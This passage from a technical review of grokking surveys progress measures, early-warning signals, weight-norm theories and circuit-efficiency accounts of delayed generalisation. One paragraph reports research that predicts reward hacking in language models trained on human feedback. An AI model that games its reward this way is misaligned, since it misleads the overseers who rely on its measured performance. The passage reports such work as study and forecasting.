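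Nanda and colleagues computed the restricted loss by setting every term to zero except these 20 terms and the constant, then measuring the loss of what was left. They computed the excluded loss by removing only the key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs.

Memorising training pairs does not favour particular frequencies, so a network that has done so should have logits spread over all the terms. Deleting the 20 terms, about 0.16% of the total, should barely affect its training loss, and keeping only those terms should ruin its answers. A network that computes sums by rotation should show the opposite pattern, with a low restricted loss and a high excluded loss. The excluded loss needs training data because a memorising network fails on unseen pairs with or without the key frequencies. Both solutions give the right answers on the training pairs, so removing the key frequencies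 there shows which solution the network is using.

Nanda and colleagues tracked two other quantities. The first is the Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths in the embeddings and in the weights from neurons to logits. This coefficient is near 0 when all the values in a list are equal and near 1 when a few values make up almost all of the total, so a high value means that the network has concentrated on a few frequencies. The second is the sum of the squared weights, which is the square of the weight norm.

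### Three phases

These quantities divided the main run into three phases. Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch is one step.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls with training loss | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

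During circuit formation, the training loss stayed flat, so the usual curves did not show the change in the network. The excluded loss rose, however, which shows that the network relied more and more on the key frequencies to answer the same training pairs. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly in this phase and sharply during cleanup, when the Gini coefficients also rose steeply.

Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup because the logits sum the contributions of the memorising and generalising solutions. On an unseen pair, the memorising part adds scores unrelated to the right answer, and these can outweigh the generalising circuit's scores. Nanda and colleagues checked this by keeping only the five key frequencies at each stage of training. The altered network was more accurate than the full one, so the circuit could already generalise while memorisation still obscured its answers.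 They attribute both circuit formation and cleanup to weight decay, arguing that the finished circuit fits the training set with smaller weights.

The other four runs with the same design went through the same phases. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times in different runs. The time at which a network fits its training set is therefore a poor guide to when it will grok.

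Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured restricted and excluded loss again in 29 one-layer transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. They saved the weights every 250 steps and aligned the runs at the step where test accuracy reached 95%. Restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 1,970 steps before that point, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,030 steps before it.

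Whether these measures give advance notice depends on where the jump in test accuracy begins. Average test accuracy was 16% at 3,000 steps before it reached 95%, against about 1% for guessing, and it was around 60% when excluded loss was halfway through its rise. In these runs, restricted loss gave some warning, while excluded loss rose largely in step with test accuracy. Even so, the network depended on the circuit before it could generalise well. At 3,000 steps before the 95% mark, its loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed averaged 4.8, slightly worse than the 4.57 from guessing evenly.

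The two papers also interpret excluded loss differently. Nanda and colleagues treat its rise as a sign of circuit formation, whereas Mehendale and Chopra treat it as a sign that the memorising parts are disappearing. The definition supports the second reading at least in part, because removing the key frequencies leaves mostly what the network memorised. If excluded loss rises, that memorised material is no longer enough to fit the training data, so some of the cleanup must overlap with circuit formation.

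### Dependence on the finished circuit

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the weights at the end of training and then applied the measures to earlier steps. Because each run settles on different frequencies, nobody can compute these two losses this way until a run has finished. In a footnote, they suggest instead computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest. The resulting curves looked broadly similar. This version does not require knowing the frequencies in advance, but it does require knowing that the network will add using waves.

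The Gini coefficient does not detect generalization in every network. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Several of these networks answered nearly every test pair correctly, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks trained with weight decay.

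The evidence for a causal link is also limited. Deleting the key frequencies shows that the network's output depends on them at that step, but not that strengthening them earlier would bring the jump forward. Barez and colleagues draw this distinction for the induction head, a circuit in language models that continues repeated sequences. Catherine Olsson and co-workers built part of that circuit into the network's design, and the related ability then appeared earlier in models with more than one layer. That experiment tested whether forming the circuit causes the jump, which cannot be tested by ablating a trained network.

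Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when test accuracy will jump. Restricted loss falls for thousands of steps, but they have no theory of how far it must fall before that happens.

### Signals before the jump

Several groups have looked for signals that do not require a finished circuit. Notsawo and colleagues (2023) used oscillations of the loss early in training as such a signal in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They attribute these oscillations to the network escaping steep regions around local optima, points where every small change to the weights raises the loss. The signal comes long before the jump, but according to Howe it predicts only whether a network will grok. It is also unlikely to work for every network, since many of Nanda's one-layer networks grokked without the large, recurring oscillations that other researchers had linked to grokking.

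*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which the weights moved mostly along a single line. The curvature of the loss at right angles to that line grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Across 43 runs with very different learning rates, this lead time was proportional to the grokking time raised to the power 1.27, so a run that took twice as long to grok had a lead time about 2.4 times as long.

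When the researchers in those experiments suppressed the part of the gradient at right angles to the main line, the network did not grok, so movement in those directions appears necessary. Increasing the curvature did not make the network grok any sooner, so the curvature itself does not determine the timing.

Mehendale and Chopra tested another early signal, the Fourier inverse participation ratio, which measures how close each unit's weights come to a single wave. To compute it, they scale the unit's squared Fourier strengths to add up to 1, then sum the squares of the scaled values. A perfect wave gives 0.5, because its strength is split evenly between a frequency and its mirror image, while unstructured weights give 0.02 to 0.03. Earlier work had found that this ratio rises during grokking, and computing it requires no test answers.

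In their experiments, the ratio rose before the jump in nearly every transformer that grokked. But it also rose in all seven transformers that memorised without generalising, and in five networks trained on random answers, where there was no rule to find. As an early warning, it would have been wrong in every run that never grokked, and this would not have been clear without those control runs.

### Signals that come with the jump or after it

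Gu and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert \phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert$$

Here $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of the number i, and the number after p − 1 is 0. They report that MED and test loss change almost identically. MED is therefore convenient for tracking grokking from the weights alone, but it gives no advance notice of grokking because it changes with test loss.

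It is also doubtful that MED measures what its definition suggests. In Nanda's main network, adding 1 moves a number almost half a turn at frequency 52. If the network's five circles were equally large, consecutive numbers would be nearly a fifth further apart than a typical pair, so a fall in MED would have to come from the embeddings shrinking as a whole, as weight decay makes them do. Gu and colleagues argue that evenly spaced embeddings are not enough for grokking, because the training pairs must also be spread well across the table. If so, MED could fall in a network that never generalises.

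The rank of the weight matrices falls later still. A matrix can act along many independent directions, and its effective rank is roughly the number that matter. Several researchers had seen this rank fall as networks grok, and some had proposed that a pressure towards simpler matrices causes the jump in test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra found that all 29 transformers fitted their training sets within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the 95% mark, regardless of when a run reached it. The fall began earlier, but in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already passed 10% by then.

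They also tested whether low rank drives grokking by limiting matrices to low rank from the start. If it does, these networks should grok sooner. Instead, limiting the embedding matrix prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. For the matrix that feeds the neurons, the mildest limit left the average onset about the same, and stricter limits delayed grokking or made it less reliable. Restricting a matrix this way changes how it trains even when the limit has no effect, so they compared these runs with networks built the same way but without the limit. This careful test indicates that falling rank is a correlate of grokking in their networks rather than a cause.

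*ILDR* (2026) reports a similar problem with weight norm, which usually shifts at or after the transition, and finds that the entropy of the weight matrices' singular values gives little advance warning. It proposes instead measuring how cleanly the network's internal values separate the possible answers, a separation that could in principle improve before test accuracy does.

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, separately trained 64 transformers on addition modulo 113 and asked whether the pattern of similarities between their weights changes when they grok. They used one set of weights from the plateau before grokking and one from after it, so the comparison could not give advance warning of grokking.

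Opus and Lu's comparison could not settle their own question either. The order of the neurons in a layer does not affect what a network computes, so researchers have to match up the neurons of two networks before comparing their weights. Opus and Lu's program reordered the weights but not the constants that each layer adds to its inputs, so the reordered network no longer computed the same function. Under the rule they had set before seeing the results, the outcome was "undetermined".

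### Predicting the time

Another approach is to predict the grokking time from the training settings. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, researchers can derive this time exactly in some simple models, including linear ones, from the sample size, regularisation strength and geometry of the problem. For networks trained on modular arithmetic, Opus and Lu cite a formula that Kataria fitted to 384 configurations in 2026. It explains 73% of the variance in onset times, which shrink roughly with the square root of the learning rate. But such a formula gives only one time per configuration. Mehendale and Chopra trained 29 transformers with the same settings, and their grokking times differed more than threefold, so predicting an individual run requires a measurement from that run.

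Howe tested such predictions on 466 runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several internal signals raised the alarm a median of 10,400 steps before generalisation, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms in runs whose learned structure prevented generalisation. It worked on new random starts as long as the training method stayed the same. When Howe changed the method so that weight norm no longer fell as usual, the forecaster no longer gave early warning, because it had come to depend on the norm. A forecaster that used a range of suitable norms fixed in advance from earlier work still gave a median lead of 12,400 steps.

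Grokking was harder to forecast on modular arithmetic, where Howe's collection included runs that developed the expected internal structure but never generalised. No forecaster could keep false alarms to 5% there, because the failed runs showed more signs of progress than the successful ones did before their jumps. Another signal, which needed no labelled answers, had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. It raised false alarms on fresh runs, and had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method. These results come from one researcher's experiments, but they show how easily a signal can seem predictive when the comparison contains few failed runs. They also count against using circuit formation to forecast grokking, since a network can apparently build much of the right structure and still not grok.

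### Larger models

Nanda and colleagues listed three ways to extend progress measures to larger models. The first is to reverse-engineer a large model as thoroughly as the addition network, though they were unsure this was possible. The second, which they considered relatively plausible, is to understand small models well and use that knowledge to design measures for parts of large ones. The third is to find measures that require no human understanding.

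The most developed example uses knowledge from small models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head, which passes information about each token to the next position. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language that contained repetitions. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the models became able to continue repeated sequences. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the models formed it in almost exactly the order in which they later gained the ability. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps before the ability appeared.

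Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to networks with a different width and, separately, to a different artificial language. The predicted interval, 300 steps wide, contained the actual jump in 10 of 10 runs with the new width and 9 of 10 with the new language. The rule failed in a language where a previous-token head was useful for other reasons, giving false alarms in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction heads impossible. He removed these false alarms by also requiring an early behavioural sign of copying. The fixed lead of 975 steps did not hold when Howe changed the learning rate or the batch size, so he replaced it with a proportional rule in which the alarm comes at about 84% of the time to the jump.

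He found the same order in models that other groups had trained on real text. In the Pythia models he examined, which had between 70 million and 410 million parameters, the previous-token head was present at about 1 billion tokens of training, while the induction score was close to zero. By the next saved checkpoint, both the induction head and the ability had appeared. In OLMo-2, another family of language models, the previous-token head was also present before the ability. But all five Pythia runs made the jump at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens, so they do not test whether the timing of a particular run's jump could have been predicted.

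In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe similar cases outside grokking. In language models trained to fill in missing words, attention patterns that follow grammatical relations appeared before scores rose on a grammar test, and suppressing these patterns delayed the grammatical ability. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge, after which performance improved quickly. But they find that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers identified the structure after training and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. They also find no demonstration that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to the training of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

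Measures that do not require understanding a circuit have the same limitation so far. One of them, the local learning coefficient, measures how much the weights can vary near a solution without raising the loss much. In transformers, its estimated value changes at about the same time as recognisable stages of development. But according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training, and nobody has yet used them to predict a transition.

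The survey reports that Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted future reward hacking, the example with which Nanda and colleagues began, during the training of language models on human feedback. The predictor's inputs included the uncertainty of the model that assigns the rewards, how far the trained model had drifted from its earlier behaviour and how varied its outputs were, but it was not based on circuits. It ranked a case that led to reward hacking above one that did not 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

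## Weight norm as the explanation of the delay

Nanda and colleagues could watch a circuit form during the plateau, but they had no theory of how long it should take. Liu and colleagues had already attributed the delay, in 2022, to the slow formation of good representations, meaning embeddings arranged to suit the task.

Their main model adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a small network, the decoder, which has to produce the answer. The task is to add numbers from 0 to 9, without wrapping around. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, those of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, so the decoder receives the same input for both questions and answers 14 to both. With irregular embeddings, the decoder can still store the training answers, but it has no basis for answering the other questions.

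Liu and colleagues counted how many of the possible coincidences of this kind appeared in a trained network's embeddings. The accuracy they predicted from the embeddings alone closely matched the real accuracy. They then modelled how the coincidences arise. Two training pairs with the same answer pull their embeddings towards equal sums, and if this is the only force, the embeddings approach even spacing exponentially. When the network trains on less than about 40% of the 55 possible sums, the training pairs usually leave the spacing undetermined, so the network should not generalise. Above that threshold, more data makes the embeddings approach even spacing faster. Real networks showed the same threshold and trend, although the predicted times matched only roughly.

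This theory explains why scarce data lengthens the delay. Liu and colleagues attribute the network's early fit to its training set to a competition between the decoder and the embeddings, in which a fast-learning decoder memorises the training pairs before the embeddings are organised. When they varied the learning rates and the weight decay, grokking occurred at settings between those that produced memorisation and those that produced prompt generalisation, so they regard it as a result of badly chosen settings. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, heavy dropout brought generalisation forward to under 1,000 steps and removed grokking. Their maps of these settings do not give a formula for the delay.

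### An L-shaped and a U-shaped curve

Three members of the same team proposed such a formula later that year. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the weight norm. They built on a 2019 finding by Stanislav Fort and Adam Scherlis that networks generalise better when their weights lie within a certain range of distances from zero. This range is a spherical shell in the space of all possible weights, known as the Goldilocks zone. (The 2022 paper on representations used the same phrase for a range of training settings.)

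Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test loss that each network reached. The training loss is an L-shaped function of the norm. It is high for small norms, falls to nearly zero at a critical norm $w_c$ and stays there, because any extra norm can always go into weights that do not affect the output. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near $w_c$. Above $w_c$, many solutions fit the training set but fail on other data.

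Omnigrok calls this mismatch between training and test loss the LU mechanism. A network that starts with a norm well above $w_c$ quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. The training loss and its gradient are then almost zero, so weight decay becomes the main force on the weights. The norm shrinks slowly, and the network generalises when the norm reaches the Goldilocks zone.

### Deriving the delay

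If weight decay of strength γ is the only force, the norm w shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. Starting from $w_0$, this gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\gamma w, \qquad w(t) = w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$$

Setting $w(t)$ equal to $w_c$ and solving for t gives the delay:

$$t = \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

For a network that starts at twice the critical norm, the delay is $(\ln 2)/\gamma$, or about 23 time units at γ = 0.03 and 0.69 at γ = 1. If weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction γ times the learning rate at each step, one time unit is one divided by the learning rate, in steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the delays are about 77,000 and 2,300 steps.

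The delay is inversely proportional to weight decay but grows only with the logarithm of the starting norm, so raising the starting norm from two to four times the critical norm $w_c$ doubles the delay. A network that starts below $w_c$ should generalise without delay. With no weight decay, as in OpenAI's headline run, the formula gives an infinite delay.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested these predictions by training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, whose random weights were fixed. Both networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The student had 100 training examples, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. They multiplied the student's standard starting weights by 0.5 or 2 and trained it for 100,000 steps.

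| Starting scale | No weight decay | γ = 0.03 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | generalised early | generalised early | generalised early |
| 2 | did not generalise | generalised late (grokking) | generalised sooner |

At the larger scale, they also varied γ in finer steps between 0.03 and 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy did not change, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts.

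The experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that ordinary tasks have a Goldilocks zone. Test loss was lowest near the standard scale, which was also the scale of the teacher's weights. Because the student had the same architecture as the teacher, a perfect solution had to exist at that norm.

### Why arithmetic groks from ordinary starting weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark say that grokking is rare because standard starting weights usually have a norm no larger than $w_c$. By enlarging the starting weights and shrinking the training set, they produced grokking, mostly in a weaker form, on images, text and molecules. But this explanation doesn't seem to cover the original cases, in which networks trained on arithmetic grok from standard starting weights.

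They reply that the critical norm depends on the representation. With random embeddings of p numbers, the decoder has to learn the answers to about p² pairs separately. With orderly embeddings, it has only about p different cases to learn, which takes a smaller norm. A starting norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for orderly ones.

They supported this by repeating Nanda's experiment on addition modulo 113. The norm rose above its starting value while the network memorised, then fell below that value as the network generalised. On this account, memorising causes the excess norm.

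To study the second half of this process, they blended orderly embeddings with random ones in a small model and mapped the loss against both the norm and the share of randomness. At large norms, the training loss hardly depended on the embeddings, but the test loss depended on them strongly. The predicted path has two stages. First the norm shrinks steadily until the training loss begins to rise. The network then moves along the edge of the region where it still fits the data, towards more orderly embeddings, because these need less norm. The total time is

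$$t = \frac{L + h\tan\theta}{\eta\gamma}$$

where η is the learning rate, L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the randomness to remove and θ is the angle between the edge and the norm axis. More training data makes the angle smaller and the delay shorter. With 25 or 35 training examples, the edge did not lead to the generalising solution at all; with 45 or 55 it did.

In both versions of the formula, the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay. In transformers trained on addition modulo 113, this held over roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay, although runs from some starting points consistently took longer than others.

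The size of the delay is harder to reconcile with the simple formula. In Nanda's main run, about 8,000 steps separated the end of memorisation from the drop in test loss. Weight decay alone would have divided the norm by almost 3,000 in that time, and the network would have stopped fitting its training set long before then. Most of the delay must therefore have come from the second stage, in which the training loss counteracts the shrinking. The simple formula omits that stage, and the longer formula depends on a slope that has to be measured.

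Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested the theory most directly by removing the excess norm. They started the transformer with its weights at 0.8 times the standard scale and held the norm at that value throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so grokking nearly disappeared. A large norm therefore contributes to the delay in this network. The run does not show that the network has to reach a particular norm before it can generalise, because it tested holding the norm low but not holding it high.

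### Early and late phases of training

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) considers the mechanism plausible but the requirement of a spherical Goldilocks zone too strict. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, raise a more basic objection. In many common networks, multiplying every weight by a constant c multiplies every output by a power of c:

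$$f(c\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for the input and L for a fixed power. In a two-layer ReLU network, for example, L is 2, so doubling the weights multiplies all the logits by four. The highest logit is still the highest, and the network gives the same answers. Such a network can therefore give the same sets of answers at any nonzero norm, and a limit on what networks with small or large weights can represent cannot explain a narrow zone of good norms.

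To explain the delay, Lyu and colleagues studied how training proceeds in networks whose starting weights are some fixed weights multiplied by a large number α, with a small weight decay λ. They proved that early in training the weights shrink as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ while hardly changing direction. While the weights are this large, a tiny change of direction alters the outputs enough to fit the training set. The network therefore behaves like a kernel predictor, a much simpler model that assigns weights to a fixed list of features without learning new ones.

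This phase ends when the multiplier $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ has shrunk to about 1, which happens at

$$t \approx \frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$$

The network then has to change direction substantially, and it moves towards a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. The result has the same form as the *Omnigrok* formula, but Lyu and colleagues derived it without assuming a Goldilocks zone. They also proved that the transition becomes sharp as α grows, taking up a smaller and smaller fraction of the delay. Earlier explanations had not shown why test accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually.

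Whether the second phase improves test accuracy depends on the task. In one experiment, each input had 100,000 entries of +1 or −1, and the label depended on only three of them. Ignoring constant factors, the early solution, which spreads its weight over all the entries, needs about 300,000 examples to generalise, while the late one, which favours a few entries, needs about 100. With 256 examples, the network fitted the training set early and reached 100% test accuracy much later.

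Lyu and colleagues then constructed a task that suits the early solution. The network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets, but after much longer training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance for two possible answers. They named this "misgrokking". It is strong evidence that shrinking the weights improves generalisation only when the solution with the smaller weights also matches the rule behind the data.

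The proofs assume large starting weights, outputs that are zero at the start, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. For the late phase, they show that the network reaches a point that meets the standard necessary conditions for the smallest norm, but these conditions do not guarantee that the norm is the smallest. Lyu and colleagues checked the trend outside these assumptions by training a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. It grokked from standard starting weights, and larger starting weights or a smaller weight decay delayed the jump.

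### Does the norm cause the delay?

Several researchers have argued that weight norm merely accompanies grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a preprint by Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), summarises their findings. Gouki Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse part of a network generalises faster than a full network with the same norm. Pascal Notsawo and colleagues made networks grok with training rules that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often grew as the networks generalised. Clare Lyle and colleagues argue that what matters is the size of each update relative to the norm.

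The preprint is one of three from 2026 on this dispute, all by a small group in Hanoi led by Truong Xuan Khanh. None of the three lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it, whereas *Omnigrok* and the paper by Lyu and colleagues appeared at ICLR, which is peer-reviewed. The three preprints' claims are also not fully consistent with one another.

#### The norm-separation delay law

The first, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, extends the *Omnigrok* argument. It compares the squared norm when the network has just memorised, $V_{\text{mem}}$, with the squared norm after it generalises, $V_{\text{post}}$. Within constant factors, the delay should be

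$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

In 293 runs, mostly on modular addition, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the weight decay λ and the learning rate η. In ten transformers trained on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97, the squared weight norm typically fell from about 3,900 to about 300. The delay averaged 1,000 steps, compared with a predicted 1,251.

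The law describes the average better than the individual runs. Across those ten runs, the predicted and measured delays are essentially uncorrelated, even though the predictions used shrinkage rates fitted to the same runs. This is a weak test, since the norms were similar and the recorded times were all multiples of 200 steps.

The group also underestimates how fast weight decay alone would shrink the norm. It reports that the squared norm shrank by 0.14% per step, against an expected 0.1%, and attributes the difference to the AdamW optimiser. But removing 0.1% of every weight removes about 0.2% of the squared norm, so the norm shrank more slowly than under weight decay alone, which makes sense if the training loss opposes the decay.

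The preprint also claims to prove that no delay can occur unless the memorising network has a larger norm than the generalising one. The proof covers only delays "under the norm-separation mechanism", so it does not exclude delays with other causes. In 15 runs on sparse parities, the norm rose after memorisation and there was no delay. This agrees with the claim but does not test it in a network that groks.

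#### Holding the norm fixed

In the third preprint, Truong, Doan and colleagues used an intervention that could show whether the weight norm causes grokking or only accompanies it. Small networks trained on addition modulo 59 grokked when their norm had fallen to about 54.6, a value that varied by only 1 to 2% across different amounts of training data and so looks like a threshold. The researchers then restarted training from identical weights, let each network memorise the training data, and held its norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6 from then on.

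| Norm held at | Multiple of 54.6 | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so 54.6 was not a threshold they had to reach. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times that value, the time to grok roughly doubled with each additional tenth of that value. Beyond that range it grew more slowly. Had training stopped at 20,000 steps, the networks held at 71.0 would have appeared unable to generalise. The right-hand side of the U in *Omnigrok* may similarly depend on how long the networks trained at each norm.

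Rescaling the norm once and then releasing it changed the grokking time by no more than about 15%. Holding the norm at its natural value did not cause a delay, so the repeated rescaling itself is not responsible for the delay. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, far less than the roughly 19-fold difference between the lowest and highest norms. The relative size of the updates is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect.

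This is the best evidence that the norm affects the timing, but the group overclaims in two respects. It says that no setting of weight decay reaches the slow, high-norm states, but it compared only weight decays of 1 and above, and its own unconstrained runs at 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as in the third row of the table. The result also depends on the network's design. Many transformers include layer normalisation, which rescales the internal values to a standard size and so weakens the link between the size of the weights and the output. In a transformer with layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one set of weights high delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. Without it, the exponential pattern returned and was about twice as steep.

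#### Holding the norm equal

The second preprint, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, instead keeps the norm the same and changes something else. Its main quantity is the spectral entropy of the network's internal values just before the output, which is 1 when these values vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. In ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97, the entropy began to fall sharply an average of 1,020 steps before the network generalised.

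To keep the entropy from falling, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's internal values into each example's values at every step. The average grokking time rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. They then trained 30 more networks with the same mixing, rescaling the weights so that the norm followed its usual course. Of these, 28 grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps.

The delay can therefore change a great deal while the norm does not, so the norm alone cannot determine it. The group also calls falling entropy, rather than the norm, the primary driver of generalisation, although it says this is not a fully causal conclusion. The experiment does not rule out an effect of the norm, because it never set the norm to different values. Mixing examples may also make the task harder in ways unrelated to entropy. In a separate test, simpler networks without attention showed the same fall in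 entropy but never grokked. The reported correlation between norm and entropy, −0.248, lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.049 to 0.050.

These networks also conflict with the norm-separation law. The law requires the norm to fall, but theirs rose during memorisation and then levelled off, and they generalised while it was still high. The two sets of transformers had the same size, modulus, learning rate and weight decay, but the networks in the entropy study trained on 20% of the pairs instead of 50%. They generalised nearly 14,000 steps after memorising, a delay about 14 times as long as that of the other set. For the law to give that delay at the nominal rate of weight decay, the squared norm would have had to fall about a millionfold. With scarce data, then, most of the delay must come from something other than the time the weights take to shrink.

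## Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

A shrinking weight norm does not by itself explain why a network ends up with a rule instead of a way of memorising that needs a smaller weight norm. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit, which stores the answers, and a generalising circuit, which computes the rule. Both circuits answer the training questions correctly. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces logits of a given size with a smaller weight norm, and they argue that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

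"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that a network groks when three conditions hold: it can learn both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it takes longer to learn. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had already described the generalising circuit and watched it grow long after the network fitted its training set, so the efficiency condition most needed testing.

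### How weight decay moves norm between circuits

In this theory, training minimises the sum of two terms, the average loss on the training examples and a penalty on the weights θ:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Larger logits lower the first term, the training loss, as with the waves in Nanda's network. Varma and colleagues prove that this holds for any network that ranks every right answer first. With 113 possible answers, a logit lead of 10 over every wrong answer gives a loss of about 0.005, and a lead of 11 gives about 0.002. The training loss therefore keeps pushing the weights up, while weight decay, whose strength is α, pushes them down.

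On a training example, both circuits raise the logit of the right answer, so their contributions add up and either can replace the other. If the more efficient generalising circuit takes over a little of the logit that the memorising circuit supplied, the training loss stays the same and the weight norm falls, so the total loss falls. Training therefore keeps shifting logit to the generalising circuit long after the network answers every training question correctly. On an unseen example, the circuits raise the logits of different answers, and the network's answer changes once the generalising circuit contributes more than the memorising one.

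In Varma and colleagues' account, the weight norm falls because one circuit replaces another, whereas in *Omnigrok* the norm falls first and generalisation follows. They consider the two accounts compatible. They suggest that very large starting weights are one way to make the generalising circuit slow to learn, and expect that something else makes it slow in arithmetic.

In one randomly chosen run on addition modulo 113, the generalising circuit replaced the memorising circuit. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the weight norm was at its peak. Over the next 1,300 steps, the norm fell and the generalising circuit came to contribute more than the memorising circuit to the correct answer's logit. Test loss began to fall at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

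### Two earlier versions

Nanda and colleagues had similarly speculated in an appendix that the complexity of memorising grows with the training set while the complexity of the rule stays constant, so the two must cross at some dataset size. They compared the solutions by the size of the weights each needs to reach the same training loss, which is close to Varma's notion of efficiency.

The claim that grokking and double descent are aspects of one phenomenon comes from Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*. They describe a network as a set of patterns, each a way of classifying examples. The share of training examples that pattern i classifies correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

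$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-s_i(t-b_i)}}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the largest share of the training set the pattern can reach, $s_i$ its learning speed and $b_i$ the midpoint of its rise. Each pattern also has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it generalises to unseen examples. Davies and colleagues used a fast pattern that generalises well, a slightly slower one that generalises poorly and a slow one that generalises well. They could turn a double-descent curve into a grokking curve by changing only how much of the training set the two well-generalising patterns can reach.

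The model must also include a preference between patterns. Suppose an overfitting pattern never works on unseen examples and a slow pattern always does. Without a preference, the model averages the two once both classify the whole training set correctly, and test accuracy stops at 50%. It reaches 100% only because Davies and colleagues let the slow pattern override the overfitting one. They attribute this to the network's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, but do not explain where the bias comes from. Varma and colleagues credit them with the same three conditions and offer efficiency as the explanation for the bias.

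Weight decay probably does not explain the preference for the generalising solution in Davies's experiments. Davies and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97, typically for 400,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.00001, a hundred-thousandth of OpenAI's most common setting. Over a whole run, decay that weak would shrink an unused weight by about 0.4%. Some of these networks still generalised late, so something else must have favoured that solution.

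### A simulation with two controls

Varma and colleagues built a small simulation to check that their three conditions are enough to produce grokking. Its circuits are fixed tables of answers. Both give the right answer a logit of 1 on every training example. On unseen examples, the generalising table does the same, while the memorising table gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The program learns only how strongly to weight each table:

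$$\text{logits} = w_G\,C_{\text{gen}} + w_M\,C_{\text{mem}}$$

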